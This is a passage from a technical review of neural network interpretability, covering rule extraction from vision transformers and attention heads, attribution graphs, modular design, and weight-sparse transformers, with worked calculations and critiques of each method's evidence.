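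### Rules from vision transformers

Vision transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks in image recognition. They split an image into patches that all exchange information with one another, so they have no filters that each detect a local pattern. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts NeSyFOLD to these networks. The result, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's final classifier with a layer of 128 units inspired by sparse autoencoders. Training encourages images of the same class to produce similar activations, activations to be close to 0 or 1, and few units to be on at once. NeSyViT then rounds the activations and passes them to FOLD-SE-M as before.

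NeSyViT averaged 98% accuracy on the seven tasks, compared with about 93% for a standard vision transformer. When classifying ten kinds of room, it reached 94% with about ten rules and 14 conditions in total, while the standard transformer reached 76%. On the traffic signs, it used 43 rules and 51 conditions and was one percentage point less accurate than the standard transformer. The training method may account for much of the improvement, since it changes the transformer's representations as well as its final layer.

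The rules make the final decision, so they describe the last step of the new system exactly, but they don't describe the standard transformer. On images of ten kinds of room, the two systems must disagree at least 18% of the time, given their accuracies.

For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules with one condition each were 99% accurate:

- If there is a bed, the room is a bedroom.
- Otherwise, if there is no "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range", it is a bathroom.
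- Otherwise, if there is a refrigerator, it is a kitchen.

The second rule works because the system only has to choose between three rooms and has already identified the bedrooms. Without those limits, the rule would classify a garage with no refrigerator as a bathroom. The labels are a bigger problem. Padalkar and Gupta report that the "bed" unit consistently responded to beds in bedroom images, but that the other two units responded to mixtures of things. They consider the rules' logic valid but some of the labels misleading.

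The small size of the rule set may be a warning that the predicates stand for whole classes rather than the objects they are named after. The training encourages each unit to respond mainly to images of one class, and there is about one rule per class. A unit might therefore detect bedrooms as a whole and get the label "bed" because most bedrooms have one. The first rule would then mean little more than "if it is a bedroom, it is a bedroom", and would leave unexplained how the 12 transformer layers below the rules recognise a bedroom. Bedroom photographs can't show whether the unit detects the bed or the room, because the two nearly always appear together. Testing this would require images of beds in shops and gardens, and of bedrooms with the bed removed.

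## Rules and programs extracted from language models

A language model predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the architecture that Michaud and colleagues left to future work. Since 2025, researchers have extracted rules and programs from parts of these networks, mainly the attention heads.

### What an attention head does

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Its layers add information to these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, while layers of ordinary units, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

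An attention layer contains several heads, and each head does two things. It calculates how much attention the current token should pay to itself and to every earlier token, and it copies information from them in those proportions. At the current token t,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

where vᵢ is the information copied from token i and aᵢ is the attention paid to it. The attention comes from scores:

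aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

The score sᵢ depends on both the current token, which supplies the "query", and token i, which supplies the "key". Since a head's attention adds up to 1, a token can only gain attention if others lose it. A token can therefore change the head's output just by drawing attention away from another token.

### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned an attention head's calculation into rules. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the head's inputs and outputs, then asked which input features activate a given output feature. They answered this using two scores calculated from the weights. The value score of a key feature is how much it raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score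 of a query feature and a key feature is how strongly the query feature draws the head's attention to the key feature. The output feature's activation is a sum of value scores weighted by attention, which itself depends on the attention scores summed over pairs of query and key features.

The pairs give rise to three types of rule, which Friedman and colleagues illustrate with an invented example about Canadian cities.

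- A skip-gram rule activates the output feature when one thing follows another at any distance: "[Canadian city] … speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses it: "[Montreal] … speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two things occurs more often.

A small calculation shows how the types are related. Suppose that at the word "speaks", "Vancouver" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, and "Montreal" has an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5. Four other tokens in the text have scores of 0 for both.

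| Cities mentioned | Attention to Vancouver | Attention to Montreal | Weighted sum | "English" active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | Yes |
| Montreal | – | 0.83 | −0.42 | No |
| Vancouver and Montreal | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.08 | No |
| Vancouver twice, Montreal once | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.12 | Yes |

The skip-gram rule "Vancouver … speaks → English" is wrong in the third row. Adding "unless Montreal occurs" makes the rule right in that row but wrong in the fourth. An exact rule would have to count and weigh the mentions, much like the weighted sums that remained in Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules. A researcher who looked only at texts that strongly activate the feature would see many mentions of Vancouver and might never learn that Montreal matters.

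Friedman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so each output feature could depend on about 604 million pairs. They narrowed these down to the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the two scores. The second measures, on a small set of texts, how much the output feature would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly. The rules predict that the output feature is active if any selected pair occurs.

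Around 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. Ranking the rules by measured effect found more of the activations with fewer rules but also produced more false positives. A single rule, "If … then", explains most of the activity of one first-layer feature. Another first-layer feature responds to various texts about vehicles and needs a longer list of rules. In higher layers, the rules fit less well and more of them are needed.

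The test was easy, though. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the texts that activated it most strongly with an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. (The main text gives 100 of each, the appendix 150.) This left out weak activations, as did Padalkar and colleagues' labelling of image filters. Texts that nearly match the pattern without activating the feature were also unlikely to appear, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that this makes the rules' precision look better. Using equal numbers also makes precision higher than it would be in ordinary text, where a feature may be rare. For example, if rules detect 95% of a feature's activations and wrongly flag 5% of the other tokens, 95% of their positive predictions are right in a balanced test, but only about 16% are right in ordinary text where the feature is active on 1% of tokens.

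Absence rules are an example of what such a test can miss. Friedman and colleagues looked for them by taking each feature's best pair and searching for a "distractor", a key feature that attracts more attention from the same query and has a negative value score. For instance, one first-layer feature is active at the "com" of a web address unless "twitter" occurs in the text. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so it works mainly by drawing attention away from the "://" that would otherwise activate the feature.

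The paper gives different figures for how common absence rules are. The abstract reports them in over a fourth of features and the introduction in over a third, both apparently for the first layer. The results section reports a distractor for most features. This last figure probably covers all layers together, because distractors become more common in higher layers. All these figures count distractors found in the weights. With 24,576 candidates, some will meet the definition by chance and rarely occur in real text alongside the pair they disturb. Among texts that contained the skip-gram pattern, between 5% and 25% also contained the distractor. In the first layer, the researchers also inserted distracting words into texts and found that the feature's activation fell further with each added copy. Absence rules therefore describe something the network does, but it is uncertain how many of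 them matter in practice.

Counting rules are the least explored. Friedman and colleagues found a few examples, including a first-layer feature that is more active when the word "games" occurs several times.

The rules are also only partly in plain English. The "if" part is readable in the first layer, where every input corresponds to a particular token. In later layers, the inputs are themselves features that need a description, and spelling them out would make the rules longer and longer or require ignoring the MLP layers. The "then" part is always a numbered feature in a dictionary. From "If … then → feature 94", a reader can learn when the feature is active but not what it contributes to the model's answer.

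### Programs that imitate attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write programs that explain attention heads. They ran four models on simple children's stories and recorded the attention patterns of every head. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of each head's patterns and asked for a Python function that would predict them from the text alone. After testing each function, they showed Claude its best and worst predictions and had Claude revise it once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head, for about $150.

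A program might send all attention to the previous token, to the first token, or from a verb to its subject. Unlike Friedman and colleagues' rules, these programs refer directly to words, positions and grammar, so their predicates have known meanings even for heads in the last layer.

Hayes and colleagues score a program by its overlap with the real pattern:

overlap = sum of the smaller of the two values for each pair of tokens / sum of the larger

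If a head divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 between three tokens and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 54%. In general, if a program places a share m of the attention correctly, the overlap is m / (2 − m).

For each head, they then searched every program written for that model and kept the one with the highest overlap. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B (about three billion). The appendix gives lower averages for the first two models, 61% and 67%, without explaining the difference. By these figures, the programs put roughly 76% to 88% of the attention in the right place. The fourth model, BERT, was the hardest to imitate, perhaps because its tokens can also attend to later ones.

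The best program for a head was written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, using the best program instead of the head's own raised the average overlap from 28% to 67%. This suggests that a few general patterns account for much of the success. Many heads send most of their attention to the first token, apparently as a default when they have nothing useful to copy, so a program that always attends to the first token will score well. Suppose a head attends to the first token 95% of the time and otherwise finds an earlier mention of a name. The first-token program would have an overlap of 0.95 / 1.05, or about 90%, but would miss the search for names. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that Llama has heads of this kind. Like fidelity in the power plant example, overlap can be high even when the program gets the rare but important cases wrong.

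They therefore ran a stronger test, replacing the heads' own attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best matches. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity by as little as 16% on average. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss in performance. Beyond that, performance declined, which they attribute mainly to the many heads that no program matched well.

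They conclude that programs can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. But when they deleted the heads instead of replacing them, GPT-2 did about as well on the questions until roughly half its heads were gone, and TinyLlama until about a third were. For these models, the 30–40% figure therefore mostly shows that the questions don't depend on those heads. Each set also has only 200 questions, so a loss of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

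The perplexity results are better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, whatever share of heads was tested. In TinyLlama, this was true once about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by over 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. The programs therefore capture something the models use, although the heads they match best seem to be those that matter least.

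Even a perfect program would predict only where a head attends, while the model's own weights would still determine what the head copies from there. As Sawant and Krejčí point out, an attention map doesn't show what information moves or whether the answer depends on it. For example, a program could correctly predict that a head attends from "speaks" to "Vancouver" without showing whether the head copies the idea of English, of Canada or of a city.

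### Attribution graphs

The main alternative method explains a single answer and focuses on the MLP layers. Anthropic published it in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

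1. Train a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the output of an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer as well as its own.
2. Build a replacement model by putting the transcoder's features in place of the MLP layers. The attention heads stay as they are.
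3. Correct it for one prompt. At each point, add whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, and fix all attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The result gives exactly the same output as the original.
4. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. Each arrow has a number, the activation of the feature it comes from multiplied by a weight, and the numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to that feature's total input.
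5. Prune it. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output.
6. Test it. Change some features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

The exact match in step 3 can make a replacement model seem more faithful than it is, because the error terms would make any replacement model match. Without the error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder, with 10 million features, reproduced the most likely next token of an experimental 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident, so this test was harder than ordinary text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model is identical to the original only on the prompt being studied, because the error terms are specific to that prompt.

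Error nodes also have no arrows leading into them, so an explanation that reaches one ends there. This was a serious problem in explaining why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised by scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Safety researchers are especially interested in unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder is likely to do badly on them because they differ from its training data.

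Ameisen and colleagues' clearest example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimates the size of the answer, leading from features for numbers near 30 and near 59 to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together identify the answer as 95.

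The feature for "6 and 9" is necessary because one step can't produce a feature that responds to a particular sum whichever numbers are added. A feature for 5, for example, would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above zero, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature will wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore uses intermediate features that work like entries in an addition table.

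When the researchers reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This fits the graph well, since the answer's approximate size stayed the same while its last digit changed. The 8 could come from adding the remaining 9 to itself, which gives 18. But reversing the feature for 9 produced 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the graph was better at predicting which part of the answer would change than at predicting the exact result. Across the graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching features off in the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

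Parts of this graph are easy to write as rules, such as "if the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, the sum ends in 5". These rules would form a program very different from the one MIPS extracted from its adder, because Haiku combines several rough methods at once.

### Why a graph is not a general rule

A graph for 36 + 59 lists the features that were active on that prompt, and another prompt may activate others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A rule taken from one graph might therefore not apply to the next, even though the model gives the same answer. The researchers group similar features by hand to deal with this, which is laborious and probably loses information.

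Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the right option. The graph didn't show how the model had identified that option, because that step had determined where the heads attended. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for questions like this. Kamath and colleagues later added a way to trace attention to pairs of features, in an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for exploring features and graphs, offers a public circuit-tracing tool that includes attention. These methods explain why a head attended to particular tokens on one prompt, while Friedman and colleagues' rules are meant to hold for all prompts.

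Some connections between features stay the same on every prompt. If one feature writes along a direction that a later feature reads, the strength of the connection depends only on the weights. One could in principle list these connections as general rules. However, superposition causes interference, in which many pairs of features have strong connections even though they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

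Two methods partly solve the problem of meaningless connections between features. One is to study a narrow subject. Among the 2,931 features active on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, most connections made sense. For example, the feature "say a number ending in 5" received input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", as a general rule of addition would require. The other method is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This removed many meaningless connections, but it also hides cases where one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active. Absence rules describe this kind of suppression, so filtering out interference may remove them too.

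Work on general descriptions continued in 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program, and studies interference in a model small enough to examine closely. Paper Notes' *Circuit Insights* summarises WeightLens, a method that looks for the stable meanings of features in a transcoder's weights, so it relies less on example text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what each weight does in transformers trained to have few connections.

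Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 publicly available transcoders with the MLP layers they imitate and found that many transcoder features were copies of single MLP units. In the later layers of most of the models, these copies accounted for about half of all activity or more. The remaining features varied more between training runs and had changed less from their random starting weights. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 features had a close match in another run. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 did, so enlarging the transcoder mostly added features that another run would not find.

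They also built replacement models from the most active units alone, with a small trained correction. These reproduced the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but reproduced the layer's activations less well. This is encouraging for decompositional extraction, which has always used units. However, a unit's strongest activations have a fairly clear meaning while its weaker ones are a mixture, and units almost never respond to one specific two-word phrase, whereas transcoder features often do.

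### What each method achieves, and on which models

The table compares the three approaches.

| | Rules for attention features | Programs for attention heads | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | When a feature of a head's output is active | Where a head looks | How one prompt led to one token |
| Agreement with the model | Good for most features, in an easy test | Average overlap of 61–79%, excluding BERT | Exact with error terms; 50% of hard prompts without them |
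| Number of statements | About 100 rules per feature | One program per head | 55 nodes for one short prompt, after pruning |
| Largest model | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 3B | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) |

The rules are the most ambitious of these extractions, but a full set would be very large. Friedman and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 features for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. At 100 rules per feature, the heads alone would need about 29 million rules, not counting any for the MLP layers. People in the island game had trouble with a correct rule of only seven clauses, so a reader could only consult a collection this large through software.

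Programs are much more compact, since GPT-2 needs only 144 of them, but they leave out what the heads copy. Graphs can be short too, but smaller graphs are less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default version with 55 nodes, and 0.58 for a version with 27 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that even pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand.

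To assess interpretability, Ameisen and colleagues relied on their own judgment and on scores from language models. Friedman and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues measured how well the descriptions matched the network, but neither group tested whether readers could use them to predict what a model would do. The addition example suggests that such tests are needed. Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature in that example against all 10,000 problems, and found that they had mislabelled several based on examples of text. For instance, they had thought the "6 and 9" feature responded to any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

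Other researchers have used the tools announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to apply graphs to larger open-weight models. Shabalin and Piotrowski used graphs built from MLP units to look for features related to distress in Gemma 3 27B. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes such graphs for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

All these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026. GPT-2 is seven years old, and several newer generations of Anthropic's models have replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was small even in 2024. Friedman and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 64-token passages, and an attribution graph explains the choice of one token. But leading models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they often work through long tasks with many steps. Explaining one such answer token by token would take thousands of graphs,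 and an engineer would still have to work out how they fit together.

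## Modular design as an aid to understanding and maintenance

The networks in the last section learned their own internal organisation, which researchers then had to interpret. Modular design is meant to make this easier by dividing a system into parts that a person can study one at a time. Modules are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that they typically specialise in particular functions, exchange little information and can mostly work without one another. A system can have only some of these properties, so it matters which ones an argument for modules relies on.

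### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the advantage of modular construction with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus stops to answer the phone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

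Suppose each added part carries a 1% risk of interruption. Tempus then finishes a watch on about 4 attempts in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he succeeds with each on about 90% of attempts (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. The ratio under these assumptions is closer to 2,000, because Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and therefore take ten.

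The story explains why systems with stable parts are easier to assemble or evolve, but it doesn't show that they are easier to understand. For that, Simon relied on a property he called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide the rooms into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature throughout the building.

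If the building has 100 rooms with ten cubicles each, there are 499,500 pairs of cubicles, any of which might matter in a system without this structure. In the building, one can instead study the 45 pairs within each room and then the 4,950 pairs of rooms, 9,450 pairs in all.

Weak connections still have effects over time, however. A heater that changes only one room's temperature in the first hour will have warmed the whole building by the end of the week. Testing a module briefly by itself therefore can't show that changing it is safe. Simon conceded that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure. If so, the systems we know well are a biased sample and may make modularity look more common than it is.

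### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked where programmers should draw the boundaries between modules when designing a system. He pointed out that many notorious problem systems of the time were already highly modular. His example is a program that produces an index. It takes a list of lines, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. "Extracting symbolic rules" also appears as "symbolic rules Extracting" and "rules Extracting symbolic", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

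Most programmers would make each step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) a module, with a master program to run them in order. Parnas instead gave each module a design decision to hide from the others. The line storage module, for instance, is the only one that depends on how the computer stores the text. Other modules call it to get "character c of word w in line r" and would work the same way if the storage changed. The table shows which modules a programmer would have to rewrite after five likely changes.

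| Change | Modules based on steps | Modules based on hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Input | Input |
| Whether to keep all lines in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| How to pack characters together | Every module | Line storage |
| Whether to store shifted lines or just an index to them | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Shifting |
| When to alphabetize | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizing |

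Both designs divide the program into small modules with well-defined interfaces, but only the one based on hidden decisions keeps these changes local. Parnas expected the same principle to help readers by letting them study one module at a time. In the design based on steps, a reader can't understand the output module without knowing something about the three modules before it, since their methods determine the format of the tables it uses. Parnas claimed that his own design avoided this problem, but he called this his "subjective judgment" and didn't test it on readers.

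The argument assumes that the interface includes everything the other modules rely on. This is easy to get wrong. In the design based on steps, the output module relies on an unstated assumption that the alphabetizing is finished before it starts. Parnas also found a mistake in his own shifting module, whose interface specified a particular order for the shifted lines. No other module needed that order, and specifying it ruled out some better ways of producing the index.

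He also noted that both designs could produce identical programs once assembled. The module boundaries exist in the version that people read and edit, and the program can run without them. A trained neural network has only the version that runs. No programmer has specified how its parts should interact, so anyone looking for modules has to infer the boundaries and interfaces from the weights.

### Structural and functional modularity

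Structural modularity concerns connections. A common measure is the score Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 for networks of any kind. For a given division into groups,

Q = sum over all groups of [e / m − (d / 2m)²]

where m is the number of connections in the network, e the number inside the group, and d the number of connection ends attached to the group's members. The first term is the share of connections that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the connections were random. For weighted connections, one adds up their strengths instead of counting them.

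A network of eight units in two groups of four, with all six possible connections inside each group and one between the groups, has m = 13 and Q = 2 × (6/13 − 0.25), or about 0.42. Q falls to 0.25 with four connections between the groups, and to −0.07, slightly worse than chance, with all sixteen. The maximum Q for two groups is 0.5. Searching for the best division can produce a fairly high Q even in a random network, so a score means little without a random network for comparison.

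Filan and colleagues made this comparison for neural networks in 2021, using a related measure. For each group, they took the share of its connection strength that leads outside the group, then added up these shares. Trained networks usually divided into groups more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. So training creates some structure, but a network can divide more cleanly than chance and still fall far short of near decomposability.

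Measures based on units can also miss modules. MIPS, the program that turned recurrent networks into Python code, found a simple description of one network only after changing the coordinates, because the network's separate parts lay along directions that combined several units.

In a functionally modular network, each part does one job, so the network uses separate weights for different jobs and reuses the same weights whenever the same job comes up. Csordás and colleagues tested for this in 2021 by freezing a trained network and learning a mask that sets as many weights as possible to zero while preserving one subtask. The remaining weights are the ones the subtask needs. The networks often separated different jobs, but they mostly failed to reuse weights. One network had to add either of two pairs of numbers, and it learned addition largely separately for each pair, so repairing a mistake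 in how it added one pair would have left its addition of the other unchanged.

Later work on language models is somewhat more encouraging. Salatiello cites studies that found components models reuse across similarly structured tasks. The best known are induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more likely prediction. He reports that such components give models, especially larger ones, some ability to recombine skills. This is evidence that models contain functional parts, but not that a whole model divides into them.

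### Training networks to be modular

Salatiello argues that modularity is a basic principle of both natural and artificial intelligence, and that AI research undervalues it. He begins by noting that training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours, while a human brain uses about 3 in its first 18 years. He thinks specialised modules partly explain why people learn so efficiently. The comparison alone can't show this, because brains differ from GPT-3 in many other ways. He also surveys the advantages of modules in engineering, evolution and machine learning.

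The review compares how many units shallow and deep networks need to approximate functions made of simple parts. Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. To approximate it with error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−8/s) units, where s measures how smooth the function is. A deep network whose layers match the function's structure needs on the order of 7 × ε^(−2/s). For ε = 0.1 and s = 1, that is about 100 million units compared with about 700, ignoring constant factors. A modular design can therefore need far fewer units if it matches the task.

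However, the review's definition of a modular model is very broad. Formally, a model is modular if one can write it as

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, mₖ(x))

where the m's are the modules and φ combines their outputs. Any function fits this formula with a single module and a φ that does nothing. Salatiello also counts layers and even individual units as implicit modules, which makes every deep network modular. This supports his claim that modularity is everywhere, but it gives a reader no help with a network of a billion units.

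His account of networks with deliberately separate modules is more informative. These networks can recombine what they have learned very well if the designers know how the task divides and assign the modules accordingly. If the designers don't know, the modules often fail to specialise and bring no consistent improvement. Béna and Goodman found in 2021 that modules specialise more readily if very few connections join them and each has only a few units. Bahdanau and colleagues found that giving each module a group of related subtasks can work better than giving it just one, because the module can learn what the subtasks have in common. The division that works best may therefore not be the easiest to explain.

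Liu, Gan and Tegmark's brain-inspired modular training, from 2023, tries to let the division emerge by itself. It gives every unit a position in space and adds a cost for long connections:

total loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (length of connection × size of weight)

The penalty then favours placing units that work together close to each other, and it shrinks connections that contribute little towards zero. Training by small adjustments can't move a unit across the network, so the program also swaps the positions of two units whenever this lowers the penalty. A swap only renumbers the units, so the network still computes the same function. On small problems, such as fitting formulas with independent parts, the method produced networks with modules that are visible in a diagram. However, the penalty competes with the prediction error, so a penalty weight λ large enough to produce a clean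 diagram can also remove connections that the network needs. These demonstrations used networks far smaller than a language model.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

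To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single units or attention channels, and the nonzero weights that join them, called edges. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model depended on it.

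In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A "quote detector" unit in the earliest MLP layer is active at any opening quotation mark, and a "quote type" unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the string. This explanation covers every weight in the circuit, whereas an attribution graph does not explain how the attention patterns arise.

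Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted mistakes from this. One opening bracket among five tokens gives the same average as two among ten, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. It did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made it close two. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. The researchers used their knowledge of a circuit to predict correctly how the whole network would respond to particular inputs, which is much stronger evidence of understanding than a low number of edges.

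Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. Some nodes also served other functions elsewhere in the training data, and harder tasks involved more of these nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the deleted parts at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 critique, raises the concern that the search selects whatever subset gets the right answers, and that this subset might not work the way the full model does.

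Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could recover the lost ability by making the model wider, and a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. But they think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists both the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling as problems.

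A less compute-intensive use of sparse models might be to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar change to a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from a four-layer model, but they suggest some parts found in a sparse model have counterparts in a dense one.

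In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested how far readability extends beyond chosen tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a collection of texts the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short Python functions. To score a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, then only where it did not. If the first restoration repairs 80% of the damage and the second repairs 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A description also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions.

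| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers and count only descriptions that held up on ten new samples of text. Sparse training clearly helps, since the two story models differ only in sparsity, but about 85% or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short description. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had one. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, so a reader would still need to know what it does.

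The features in these models are also simple. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Its units specialise in surface grammar, characters' states and basic storytelling conventions. According to the paper's limitations section, abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of that size.

### Experts in language models

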